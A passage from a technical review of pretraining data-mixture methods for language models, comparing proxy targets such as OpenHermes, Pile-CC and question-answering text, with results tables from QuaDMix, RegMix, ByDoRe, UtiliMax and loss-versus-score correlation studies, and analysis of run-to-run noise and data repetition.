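Allen-Zhu's figures don't cover MMLU, but we can calculate how much noise between runs would explain the gaps. If repeated runs of each mixture had a standard deviation of s points, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.41s. With s at about 1.8, chance would produce a gap of 5 points or more one time in twenty. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on individual benchmarks for some training sets at 1B parameters, so the advantage over the average-loss mixture is probably real, but not certainly. For chance to produce the 12-point advantage over the token-proportional mixture as often, s would have to be above 4, which seems unlikely.

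The spread of scores across the last checkpoints of a single run gives a rough estimate of run-to-run noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1B models, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of one run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of one 1B model ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. Testing the last 20 checkpoints of each 7B model would have required no extra training.

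Repeating the training is more reliable. *AutoData* (2026), a system that searches for ways to select pretraining text, trains four small models from different seeds for every candidate selection, all on the same sample of documents, because single small runs vary too much. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation. This is practical for small search models, but four runs of each 7B mixture would have quadrupled the compute for the most compute-intensive part of the evaluation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) cites cost as the reason for training each model only once.

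With only four models, the ranking could be due to chance. If all four mixtures were equally good, the OpenHermes model would still come first on CORE one time in four, and the two fitted mixtures would take the top two places one time in six. The size of the MMLU and BoolQ gaps is better evidence than the ranking.

### Proxy or share of web text?

Suppose the OpenHermes mixture really is better. The experiment still can't show that fitting to OpenHermes was the reason, because the four mixtures also differ in simpler ways. The most obvious is the share of web text:

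| Mixture | Web text | CORE tasks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28.6% | 53 |
| Average-loss | 37.2% | 56 |
| OpenHermes | 64.7% | 58 |
| Token-proportional | 78.9% | 52 |

Scores rise with the web share and then fall. This would happen if models did best with roughly half to two thirds web text and nothing else about the mixture mattered, or if OpenHermes were an excellent proxy. With seven weights and only four models, many other explanations are possible, such as a benefit from raising StackExchange above its natural 3.3% without cutting the web too far.

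It would have been useful to train a fifth model on a sensible mixture chosen without a proxy. One candidate is the compromise mentioned earlier, which takes the square root of each proportional weight and rescales. It gives 55% web text, 8% StackExchange and 9% Wikipedia, and differs from the OpenHermes mixture in only about 15% of the tokens. If a 7B model trained on it scored 58 on CORE, the search would have added nothing, whereas a score of 54 would make the case for OpenHermes much stronger.

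The average-loss mixture may also have been at a slight disadvantage because it called for 27 billion tokens of StackExchange, which has about 21 billion, so its model read that text about 1.3 times. The small runs used at most 46 billion tokens, with no more than 40% from any domain, so they never ran out of StackExchange. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that their law assumes an endless supply of each domain. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption. It replaces the number of target-domain tokens with an effective number that accounts for repetition, and adds a penalty that grows with the target's share of the mixture.

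Heavy repetition can raise a model's loss. In one experiment in that paper, a model trained for 30 billion tokens had a loss of 2.80 when its high-quality text came from the top 1% of pages, and 2.33 when it came from the next 9%, which are slightly worse but far more plentiful. Reading StackExchange 1.3 times is much less repetition and probably doesn't explain a 2-point gap on CORE. The OpenHermes mixture used about 20 billion tokens of StackExchange, just under the available supply.

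### OpenHermes as the proxy in QuaDMix

*QuaDMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, used OpenHermes in the same role, with a much larger search and smaller final models. It started from RefinedWeb, a cleaned English web crawl of more than 570 billion tokens. A classifier put every page into one of 26 domains, such as health or sports, and three existing quality filters scored it. AskLLM prompts a language model and uses the probability that it answers "Yes" as the page's score. FineWeb-Edu rates educational value, and the DataComp-LM classifier rates resemblance to OpenHermes and Reddit explanations.

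QuaDMix has seven adjustable settings for each domain. Three of them blend the filters' scores into a single ranking of that domain's pages. The other four control how often it samples a page at each rank, including the cut-off below which it samples almost nothing. Together, the 182 settings determine both which documents are chosen and how much each domain contributes, because a domain with a looser cut-off supplies more text.

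Liu, Zhou and colleagues drew 3,000 random combinations of settings, used each to select a dataset of 1 billion tokens, and trained a 1M-parameter model on each dataset. They measured each model's loss on 10,000 examples from OpenHermes. They fitted a tree-based regression to 2,800 of the results to predict loss from the settings, and checked it on the other 200. They then used the regression to predict the loss for 100,000 new combinations, and chose the average of the ten with the lowest predictions. In a second version of the search, they replaced OpenHermes with training questions from HellaSwag, both halves of ARC, MMLU and TriviaQA.

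The main comparison used 530M-parameter models, each trained for 500 billion tokens on the text one method selected. Each model's score is its average over nine benchmarks.

| Method | Tokens selected | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| QuaDMix, benchmark questions as proxy | 30 billion | 39.5 |
| QuaDMix, OpenHermes as proxy | 30 billion | 39.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter alone | 30 billion | 37.4 |
| DataComp-LM filter alone | 30 billion | 36.7 |
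| AskLLM filter alone | 30 billion | 35.5 |
| RegMix | 500 billion | 33.6 |
| Random selection | 500 billion | 32.3 |

With OpenHermes as the proxy, QuaDMix beat random selection by 6.7 points. The mixture doesn't account for all of that gain. RegMix, which changes only the domain proportions, beat random selection by 1.3 points, and taking the best pages according to one filter beat it by 3.2 to 5.1 points.

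Liu, Zhou and colleagues also ran a better test of the mixing part, although they don't present it that way. To study the filters, they repeated the search with only one filter switched on. The search could still adjust each domain's share and sampling curve to lower the loss on OpenHermes, but it couldn't blend quality scores. We can compare these results with those from the plain filters, which take the top pages regardless of domain.

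| Filter | Top pages only | With sampling fitted to OpenHermes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskLLM | 35.5 | 35.2 | −0.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| DataComp-LM | 36.7 | 37.3 | +0.6 |

(The two FineWeb-Edu results match in every category of benchmark, so they may describe a single model.) Fitting the domain proportions to OpenHermes made almost no difference here. The improvement came from combining filters. FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM together reached 38.7, and all three filters reached 39.0. The loss on OpenHermes was more useful for weighting the filters against one another in each domain. Pooling the three filters' selections without any search scored only 36.0, although that pool was also larger, at 74 billion tokens.

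Fitting the mixture can raise benchmark scores even when the data is already filtered for quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and fitted the mixture to benchmark questions. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, the fitted mixture raised their 1B models' average score on nine benchmarks from 54.2 to 56.2. With the DataComp-LM filter, it raised the average from 55.1 to 56.1. These gains are larger than QuaDMix's, but the domains, the target and the model size all differ, so we can't tell which of them explains the larger gains.

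The two versions of QuaDMix also allow a direct comparison of OpenHermes with benchmark text as the proxy. For the settings fitted to benchmark questions, the regression predicted a lower loss on all five benchmarks. The accuracies of the 530M models mostly agreed:

| Proxy | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | 56.5 | 39.2 | 71.1 | 34.1 | 21.6 |
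| Benchmark questions | 56.1 | 40.2 | 71.3 | 34.4 | 22.8 |

On HellaSwag, by contrast, the model fitted to OpenHermes scored higher even though its predicted loss on the questions was worse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the regression, whose predictions were less accurate for HellaSwag than for the other four tests. But the 0.4-point gap could also come from question sampling, since the margin for two models at this level is about 1.4 points on HellaSwag. The gaps on MMLU and both halves of ARC are also within their margins. Only the gap on TriviaQA, which has more than 10,000 questions, looks larger than question sampling would usually produce, and again there was only one run per method.

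A proxy set of synthetic chatbot answers gave scores within half a point of those from the benchmarks' own training questions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a general-purpose proxy. But both versions may have done well because they kept the top few per cent of pages according to good filters, and the choice of proxy may hardly have mattered.

The QuaDMix comparison also depends on repetition, because the final models trained for 500 billion tokens on 30 billion tokens of selected text, or about 17 passes, whereas the search models trained on each page once. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that this kind of mismatch is a main reason why small mixture experiments fail to scale. A domain with n tokens and a share h of a run of T tokens repeats hT/n times, so a search run a tenth as long should use only a tenth of the scarce domain to repeat the text as often. In QuaDMix the mismatch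 did no obvious harm. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues loosened the cut-offs to admit 90 billion tokens, the average fell to 36.8, and with 180 billion it fell to 35.1, although the models then repeated each page far less. It remains unknown whether a search that also made 17 passes would have found a better selection.

### Other uses of instruction text

According to *Domain2Vec*, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a different instruction dataset, LIMA, as the validation set for selecting pretraining data. LIMA is a hand-picked set of about a thousand instructions and answers. Its answers are mostly written by people, while OpenHermes's are mostly written by language models. If mixtures fitted to the two datasets had about the same weights and scores, that would suggest that question-and-answer text works in general. A large difference would mean that a developer is fitting the peculiarities of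 a particular dataset. Neither Shukor and colleagues nor Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried a second instruction dataset.

The DataComp-LM filter offers indirect evidence about how much a mixture can gain from being fitted to OpenHermes. It favors pages that resemble OpenHermes, which also changes the proportions of topics and formats in the text it keeps. Wettig and colleagues tested whether matching a filter's proportions is enough without its choice of individual pages. For the FineWeb-Edu filter, the proportions alone kept up to 84% of the benefit. They did considerably worse for the DataComp-LM filter, so the researchers concluded that it responds to something finer than broad categories. If the benefit of resembling OpenHermes comes from the choice of pages within each category, domain weights can capture little of it. However, the filter judges pages by their words and word pairs, whereas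 Shukor and colleagues measured how well a trained model predicts OpenHermes. They also had sources such as StackExchange to choose from, which may let domain weights capture more of the benefit than they could in a web crawl.

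## Full-size models trained on mixtures fitted to web text or benchmark text

Ordinary web text and question-and-answer text taken from benchmarks also did well as proxies in the correlation studies. Researchers have trained full-size models on mixtures fitted to each.

### Question-answering text against the training domains

The most direct comparison of objectives is by Belenki and colleagues, who fitted three SlimPajama mixtures using the same search runs. In those runs, they trained 280M-parameter models on 25 mixtures, for 5 billion tokens each. The first fitted mixture minimises the average loss over the seven training domains, the second minimises the average loss on question-answering text, and the third minimises the sum of the two. The regression formulas also differed slightly, because they chose a kind that predicted each loss well. They then trained a 1B-parameter model on each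 of the three mixtures for 100 billion tokens.

As in their correlation study, they took the question-answering text for fitting from ARC, OpenBookQA and MultiRC, and scored the models on ten other benchmarks. The model writes its answer in TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SQuAD 2.0 and LAMBADA, and chooses between options in COPA, PIQA, WiC, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. Both groups mostly test everyday knowledge and reading.

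| Domain | Fitted to training domains | Fitted to question answering | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 13.4% | 45.8% | 25.8% |
| C4 | 22.8% | 29.5% | 37.1% |
| Books | 9.3% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Wikipedia | 21.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| StackExchange | 14.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GitHub | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| arXiv | 7.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% |

(The search put some weights at zero, and the researchers raised these to 0.1%.)

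The first column is close to the average-loss mixture that Shukor and colleagues found with a different method. Web text makes up 36% of the first column and 37% of their mixture, and Wikipedia makes up 22% and 17%. In both studies, fitting to outside text removed nearly all of Wikipedia. The mixtures fitted to the two outside proxies differ in the other domains. The OpenHermes mixture has 13.5% StackExchange and 4.8% books, while the question-answering mixture has almost no StackExchange and 24% books. Much of the question-answering text is reading passages instead of replies to users, so the format of the proxy may account for part of this difference.

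Belenki and colleagues also trained 1B models on five other mixtures. They took the weights for DoReMi, DoGE and the exponential law of Ye and colleagues from earlier papers instead of refitting them, so these methods might have done better if their searches had used the same tokenizer and settings as the final models.

| Mixture | Web text | Perplexity, training domains | Perplexity, question answering | Accuracy on ten benchmarks |
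|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to both | 62.9% | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3 |
| Fitted to question answering | 75.3% | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2 |
| Token-proportional | 78.6% | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0 |
| DoReMi | 49.1% | 8.16 | 22.32 | 36.4 |
| Equal | 28.6% | 8.08 | 22.86 | 35.9 |
| DoGE | 47.6% | 8.07 | 22.56 | 35.4 |
| Exponential law | 37.5% | 8.48 | 22.69 | 35.3 |
| Fitted to training domains | 36.2% | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2 |

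The search worked, in that the mixture fitted to the training domains had the lowest average perplexity on them, but it also had the lowest accuracy of the eight. The mixture fitted to question answering had the highest perplexity on the training domains, with a loss 0.26 above that of the first mixture, and was 3 points more accurate. Across the eight models, the rank correlation with accuracy is 0.90 for perplexity on the question-answering text and −0.74 for perplexity on the training domains. The signs are reversed as before, so a positive value means that lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy. Three of the eight mixtures were chosen by minimising one or both of these losses, so this comparison tests the losses as objectives, which the correlations over random mixtures could not do.

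The mixture fitted to both question answering and the training domains scored as high as the one fitted to question answering alone, and its loss on the training domains was 0.12 lower. A developer who isn't sure what the benchmarks leave out would therefore do better with the combined target, for the same reason that 70/30 was a sensible compromise in the two-domain example.

The share of web text explains much of the ranking here too. Its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.76, and eight models are too few to distinguish that from 0.90. The effect is clearest on TriviaQA. The model fitted to the training domains was trained on 22 billion tokens of Wikipedia and answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, while the model fitted to question answering was trained on almost no Wikipedia and answered 17.6%. The token-proportional model, which had the most web text, answered 15.7%. A 1B model seems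 to learn more trivia from many web pages and books than from repeated training on an encyclopedia.

Books might explain why both mixtures fitted to question answering beat the token-proportional one, since the token-proportional mixture has more web text than either. LAMBADA, whose passages are from novels, accounts for the largest part of the combined mixture's 1.2-point lead. The combined mixture is 29% books and scored 24.1 on LAMBADA, while the token-proportional mixture is 4% books and scored 18.9. Some of the remaining lead is probably noise. COPA contributes 0.2 points, and all its published scores are multiples of a third of a point, as they would be if each averaged three tests on only 100 questions.

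The published version of the paper adds models with 10B parameters, again trained on 100 billion tokens, for the token-proportional and combined mixtures only. The combined mixture had the lower perplexity on the question-answering text (16.78 against 17.23) and again did better on the ten benchmarks. So a mixture chosen with 280M models still beat the token-proportional one at 36 times the size. The combined mixture also scored higher on two harder tests, with 26.5% against 25.6% on MMLU and 4.2% against 2.9% on the maths problems of GSM8K. Both results are weak evidence that it is better. Two equally good models would differ by more than 1.0 point on MMLU's 14,042 questions one time in twenty, and both models scored barely above guessing on that test.

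### Web text as the target on the Pile

Liu and colleagues chose loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text, as the target for RegMix because it correlated most strongly with benchmark scores across their 64 random mixtures. The resulting mixture was 87% Pile-CC and 6% chat logs from Ubuntu support channels, with small amounts of medical abstracts, Wikipedia and posts from the forum Hacker News. They trained a 1B model on 25 billion tokens of this mixture and compared it with models trained on the Pile's original mixture weights, which they call the human mixture, and on Pile-CC alone, the obvious choice for lowering loss on Pile-CC. They also compared it with models trained on the published weights of DoReMi and of Online Data Mixing, a method that adjusts the weights during training.

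| Mixture | Share of Pile-CC | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Online Data Mixing | 8.9% | 45.0 |
| Human | 14.2% | 45.1 |
| DoReMi | 74.3% | 46.8 |
| RegMix | 87.0% | 47.3 |
| Pile-CC alone | 100% | 46.8 |

Minimising the loss led to a mixture better than any in the random sample. On the 13 benchmarks that both tests share, the RegMix model averages 49.0, while the best of the 64 random mixtures scored 47.9. This answers one worry about the correlation study, that loss might separate bad mixtures from decent ones but not help choose among the decent ones. But the DoReMi model and the one trained on Pile-CC alone also beat all the random mixtures, averaging about 48.4. Few of the random mixtures had much web text, and the gain from using far more of it is larger than the gain from choosing the exact amount.

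RegMix's 0.5-point lead over Pile-CC alone in the first test is small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues also report a second test, averaged over five runs, with different software and no solved examples. The human mixture scored 39.5, DoReMi 41.1, Pile-CC alone 41.2 and RegMix 41.5, with standard deviations of 0.2 or 0.3. RegMix's lead over the human mixture is many times the noise, but its lead over Pile-CC alone is a little under two standard errors. Most of the lead over Pile-CC alone comes from HellaSwag, where RegMix scored 42.1 and Pile-CC alone 39.7. In the first test the two were nearly level on HellaSwag, at 44.2 and 44.1. All four mixtures scored between 28.5 and 28.9 on MMLU, too close to separate them.

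Three later papers trained their own models on the same or very similar mixtures, which gives a better idea of which results are repeatable. They are *Domain2Vec*, *RegMix-D* and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how many points RegMix's average was ahead of each alternative.

| Models trained by | Ahead of human mixture | Ahead of DoReMi | Ahead of Pile-CC alone |
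|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Domain2Vec* | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *RegMix-D* | 2.6 | 0.3 | not compared |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

RegMix's lead over the human mixture is clearly real. The evidence that fitting the mixture improves on Pile-CC alone is suggestive but weak, because if the two were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three teams that compared them would favour RegMix. Any gain from fitting averages less than half a point, while replacing most of the human mixture with web text adds about two points.

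Liu and colleagues also trained 7B models on the RegMix and human mixtures for up to 100 billion tokens. RegMix did better on most of the benchmarks, and it kept its lead where scores continued to rise with more training. The human mixture is therefore still a poor choice at 7B, but this comparison doesn't show that 87% web text is better than 100% at that size, because the human mixture was the only alternative tested.

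### Pushing the Pile-CC loss lower

If loss on Pile-CC is a good target, methods that reduce it further than RegMix does should also raise scores further. The best evidence for this comes from *RegMix-D*, which changes the mixture during training. RegMix uses only the final loss of each small search model, while *RegMix-D* records the loss at several points and fits a regression that predicts the next loss from the current step, the current loss and the mixture. At each of five switch points, it picks the mixture with the lowest predicted next loss. An offline version plans all the switches before the large model starts training. An online version uses the large model's own loss, multiplied by 1.41 to make it comparable with the losses of the search models, which are a thousand times smaller.

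In the main experiment, with 1B models trained on 25 billion tokens, all four variants had a lower Pile-CC loss than RegMix throughout training. They averaged between 47.9 and 48.4 on 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.4 for RegMix, and the variant with the lowest final loss scored highest. These results fit the proxy-loss argument, even though they come from good mixtures, where the correlations between loss and scores had been weakest.

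Each model in that experiment was trained once. The researchers also varied the number of switch points, the size of the search model and the loss correction. All 26 configurations beat RegMix, but they were all compared with the same RegMix run. If that run scored half a point low by chance, many of the wins would disappear. In the five-run test by Liu and colleagues, the average score had a standard deviation of up to 0.3. If the noise is similar here, a gap of 1.0 between two single runs is probably real, but a gap of 0.5 may not be.

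*Domain2Vec* looks for a mixture with a low Pile-CC loss without training any search models for the task. It groups a large body of English and Chinese text and code into 260 clusters and trains a classifier to assign documents to them. It then describes each dataset by the share that falls in each cluster, and chooses the training mixture whose shares are closest to those of Pile-CC. A second version predicts the loss from these shares with a regression fitted to 10,500 small models. Matching the shares assumes that training text should resemble the target text, but in Shukor and colleagues' fits the best training mixture was almost never a copy of the target.

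With models of up to 1B parameters, the two versions lowered the Pile-CC loss by 4.0% and 4.6% relative to the human mixture. The average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 42.4 to 43.2 and 43.6, so lower loss again went with higher scores. Training on Pile-CC alone, which matches the target exactly, scored higher still, at 43.9. The search probably missed this mixture because it drew its candidates at random around the domains' natural proportions and averaged the best hundred. The method would be more useful with a target such as OpenHermes, which isn't available as training text in the same way, but the benchmark experiment didn't test this.

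Yuan and colleagues' method, ByDoRe (Bayesian Domain Reweighting), trains a single small model of 1M parameters and adjusts the mixture weights during training to lower the model's loss on Pile-CC. It draws the weights from a probability distribution and adds a penalty when that distribution moves away from one in which every mixture is equally likely, which keeps the weights from following every fluctuation in the loss. The search uses 0.4 billion tokens and less than 1% of RegMix's compute.

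The penalty also keeps the mixture away from the minimum of the proxy loss. When Yuan and colleagues removed the probability distribution and optimised the weights directly, Pile-CC's weight rose to nearly 100%. With the distribution, the final mixture was 59% Pile-CC and 31% Wikipedia, compared with 87% and 2% for RegMix. They trained 1B models on each mixture for 150 billion tokens and tested them on 13 benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompts. They report an average of 48.50 for ByDoRe and 48.22 for RegMix, but the 13 scores they list for ByDoRe average 48.14, slightly below RegMix.

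RegMix and ByDoRe are very different mixtures, but they gave nearly the same average, and Pile-CC alone was close behind at 47.83. Scores on individual benchmarks differed more, so choosing between the two mixtures mostly means choosing which benchmarks to do well on. RegMix was 2.1 points ahead on HellaSwag and 2.9 on LAMBADA, and ByDoRe was 2.6 ahead on the science questions of SciQ.

The long training run repeated text, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. Assuming about four bytes per token, Pile-CC has around 60 billion tokens, so the RegMix model made about two passes over it and the model trained on it alone made two and a half. ByDoRe's mixture is 31% Wikipedia, or 46 billion tokens, which is at least nine passes over that domain. The search runs were far too short to repeat either domain this much, and the mixtures might rank differently in a run with enough text to avoid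 repetition.

Repetition could also explain the worst result for fitted mixtures in these papers. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with only two training domains, GitHub code and the Enron company's emails, and kept Pile-CC as the target. The human mixture, which nobody had optimised, scored 37.7, ByDoRe 38.4 and RegMix 33.2. RegMix got almost every LAMBADA question wrong. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a failure of rank invariance, because the domains' losses ranked in the opposite order in longer runs than in short ones. But the Enron emails contain only about half a billion tokens, so giving them even 10% of a 150-billion-token run means training on them about 30 times. Search runs of 1 billion tokens could not have shown the effect of that much repetition. In either case, the first of the two assumptions behind proxy loss failed.

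### Loss on benchmark answers as the measure

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared mixtures of Dolma, a larger and more varied open dataset. It has about 2.1 trillion tokens divided into 19 sources, including web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematics and instruction data. They trained models of 550M to 4.1B parameters on 14 to 110 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each method's results across sizes.

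Their method, UtiliMax, borrows from portfolio theory, which balances an investment's expected return against its risk. With n datasets, it chooses weights w to maximise

w₁μ₁ + … + w_nμ_n − n × (w₁² + … + w_n²)

μᵢ is an estimate of how useful dataset i is for the benchmarks. The second term penalises concentrating on a few datasets, since the estimates may be wrong. With two datasets of usefulness 1 and 0.5, the best weights are 56% and 44%, even though the first looks twice as useful. One version estimates μ by training small models on single datasets. The other uses a language model to describe what training text would help with the benchmark questions and to label samples of each dataset accordingly, which takes about 200 times less compute. If all the datasets are equally useful, only the penalty matters, and the method reduces to the older UniMax method, which makes the weights as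 even as possible without repeating any dataset more than a set number of times.

Accuracy is noisy for small models, so Held and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers. For ARC and MMLU they also divided the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options, which makes the measure follow accuracy more closely. The other tests cover code, mathematics and translation. They summarised the results by speed-up and mean rank. The speed-up is how much less compute one method needs than another to reach the same loss, read from the fitted curves. The mean rank is a method's average position across the benchmarks.

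UtiliMax did best overall when a language model estimated each dataset's usefulness, with a mean rank of 1.6 among five methods. UniMax came second with 2.0, and DoReMi was last with 4.8. The gains differed greatly by task. On competition mathematics, training with the UtiliMax mixture was 10.6 times faster than with the mixture that OLMo's developers chose by hand. On MMLU, most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, as in the five-run test by Liu and colleagues.

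These results provide little evidence about accuracy because they measure loss. They show that choosing a mixture with benchmarks in mind lowers the loss on benchmark answers, which is the first of the two assumptions. UtiliMax gained most on mathematics, but in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, loss on answers to mathematics problems did not predict accuracy on them.

Held and colleagues also compared nine existing methods under two conditions. In one, the training run was short compared with the available data. In the other, they shrank each dataset so that the models repeated text as often as they would in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens.

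| Method | Mean rank, plentiful data | Mean rank, scarce data |
|---|---|---|
| UniMax | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Equal weights | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Token-proportional | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| DoReMi, started from token-proportional weights | 9.0 | 6.4 |

Equal weights do better than proportional weights when data is plentiful but worse when it is scarce, because equal weights repeat small datasets many times during training. The advantage with plentiful data depends on the benchmarks. Dolma's three most mathematical sources (arXiv, Algebraic Stack and Open Web Math) hold 2% of its tokens, and equal weights raise their share to 16%. That should help a great deal on a mathematics test and hardly at all on a test of everyday common sense.

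### How good is the token-proportional mixture?

The two main studies on SlimPajama disagree about how strong a baseline the token-proportional mixture is. In Belenki and colleagues' test, it came third of eight, behind only the mixtures fitted with question-answering text. In Shukor and colleagues' 7B test, it had the lowest median score on the CORE tasks, 52 compared with 53 for equal weights. A 6-point gain over it on CORE is less impressive if it is a weak baseline.

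The choice of benchmarks explains most of the disagreement. Outside CORE, the token-proportional 7B model did badly on only two tests, MMLU and BoolQ. Across the other six, it had the highest average of the four models. The ten benchmarks that Belenki and colleagues used include neither MMLU nor BoolQ, and when they did try MMLU, their token-proportional 10B model scored 25.6%, close to the 25% that Shukor and colleagues found at 7B. The two studies also agree on the three benchmarks that they share:

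| Benchmark | 1B, equal | 1B, proportional | 7B, equal | 7B, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 42.3 | 45.3 | 70 | 71 |
| PIQA | 67.9 | 67.2 | 78 | 79 |
| WinoGrande | 54.2 | 54.7 | 65 | 65 |

Proportional weights are slightly better on HellaSwag in both studies and indistinguishable from equal weights on the other two benchmarks. Two things may help explain the CORE result. CORE includes kinds of tasks missing from the other suite, such as those from BIG-bench, which may reward a more even mixture. Shukor and colleagues also report CORE's median instead of the usual average.

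Model size may also matter. Li and colleagues' capacity-aware law assigns more knowledge text to larger models, which would make a mixture with only 8% Wikipedia and books less suitable at 7B than at 1B. Belenki and colleagues' 10B models don't show whether this is so, because none was trained with equal weights. Data scarcity is an unlikely explanation, because the 1B models were trained on the equivalent of 16% of SlimPajama and the 7B models on 24%. Data was therefore plentiful in both studies, and proportional weights did badly on Dolma when data was plentiful. Each mixture had a single run, so chance could explain the 1-point gap between equal and proportional weights on CORE, but it is unlikely to explain the 6-point gap between OpenHermes and proportional weights.

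The default mixtures also differ between datasets. General web text makes up 14% of the Pile's human mixture and 79% of SlimPajama's proportional mixture. Replacing the Pile's mixture with a fitted one raised commonsense benchmark scores by about 2 points, and replacing SlimPajama's raised them by about 1. SlimPajama's default was already close to the mixture that fitting to a proxy made of web or question-answering text would produce, so there was less to gain.

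Much of this could be settled without new training. Running CORE, MMLU and BoolQ on the eight 1B models, and the ten benchmarks on the four 7B models, would separate the effect of the benchmarks from that of model size. Measuring the 1B models' loss on OpenHermes would show whether it ranks them as well as their loss on the question-answering text did. Only the effect of chance requires more training, and three runs each of the equal and proportional mixtures at 1B would be enough for a first estimate.

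## Evidence from models with different training data and makers

Each experiment so far compares models that one team trained under the same settings. Far more evidence is available on models from different organisations, which differ in training text, size and design. Researchers can measure every model's loss on the same text, plot the losses against benchmark scores, and see whether one curve passes close to all the points.

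A developer who chooses a mixture by its proxy loss assumes that the curve relating loss to benchmark score stays the same when the training data change. Suppose instead that models trained on mixture A follow the line score = 90 − 20 × loss, and models trained on mixture B follow score = 84 − 20 × loss. Moving from A to B lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.8. On A's line that would raise the score from 50 to 54, but on B's line the score falls to 48 despite the lower loss.

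### A nearly straight line across 31 models

The best-known evidence for a single curve comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. The title refers to an old result in information theory that any model that predicts text can compress it. A compressor can give short codes to the tokens the model expects, and the average code length equals the loss. The researchers measured loss in bits per character instead of per token because developers' tokenizers split text differently.

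The study covered 31 public models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and several models specialised in code or mathematics. The test text was the newest available, all from the second half of 2023 or shortly before, so that the models would not have trained on it. Each of three areas had its own text and benchmarks.

| Area | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
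| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages from Common Crawl | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | arXiv mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math | −0.953 |

These are Pearson correlations between loss and average score. Across all three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight-line fit predicted the models' average scores with an error of about 3 points.

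The correlation between loss and benchmark scores depended on the text used to measure loss. It was much weaker when the researchers paired the mathematics benchmarks with loss on web pages, or the knowledge benchmarks with loss on code. Measuring loss on textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation with MMLU from −0.89 to −0.93. Among models that differ only in their mixture, the most useful proxies also resembled the benchmarks.

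The mathematics figure leaves out the three Qwen models, which scored above the line. They gave unusually high probabilities to questions from GSM8K and MATH, which suggests that they had trained on those questions. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure general ability, but they are also an example of training data moving a model off the line.

### How much of the correlation is model size

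Huang and colleagues published the loss and score of every model, so we can check how much of the correlation comes from model size. In the knowledge area, 19 general-purpose models had average scores between 47.9% and 63.2%. Grouping them into four size classes accounts for 88% of the variance in those scores, and loss alone accounts for 87%.

| Parameters | Models | Range of scores | Correlation of loss with score |
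|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7B | 7 | 47.9–57.1 | −0.81 |
| 13–15B | 3 | 54.2–56.1 | −0.05 |
| 30–40B | 3 | 58.7–61.8 | −0.77 |
| 50–72B | 6 | 61.0–63.2 | −0.31 |
| All | 19 | 47.9–63.2 | −0.94 |

The first and fourth rows are the informative ones, because a correlation over three models means little. The correlation of −0.81 among the smallest models weakens to −0.67 without Mistral 7B. Models can also be far from the fitted line. Mistral 7B has a loss of 0.605 bits per character and Llama 2 7B has 0.612, so the line predicts a gap of about 1 point between their scores, but the actual gap is 6 points.

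Larger models do better at nearly everything, so size alone would produce a strong correlation between loss and scores even if the two were otherwise unrelated. The correlation is weaker within size classes partly because the scores there span a narrow range, as they did among the Pile mixtures with the most web text, but a developer comparing good mixtures faces the same narrow range. Among the six largest models, the scores span 2.2 points, while the line's typical error in this area is 1.9.

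*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows the same thing with eight versions of a 150M-parameter model, seven of which trained on text altered in different ways. All seven beat the 41.0% average accuracy of the baseline, which trained on unaltered text, but the version with the lowest loss wasn't the most accurate. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of accuracy, too little to distinguish from noise on individual benchmarks.

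### Predicting scores within one training set

Keeping the training data fixed removes one source of scatter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11M to 6.9B parameters on three datasets: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured loss on held-out C4 text and related it to the average error rate on a group of benchmarks:

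error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to smaller models. Under this formula, each equal drop in loss removes more errors than the one before, so how much a given drop helps depends on the model's current loss.

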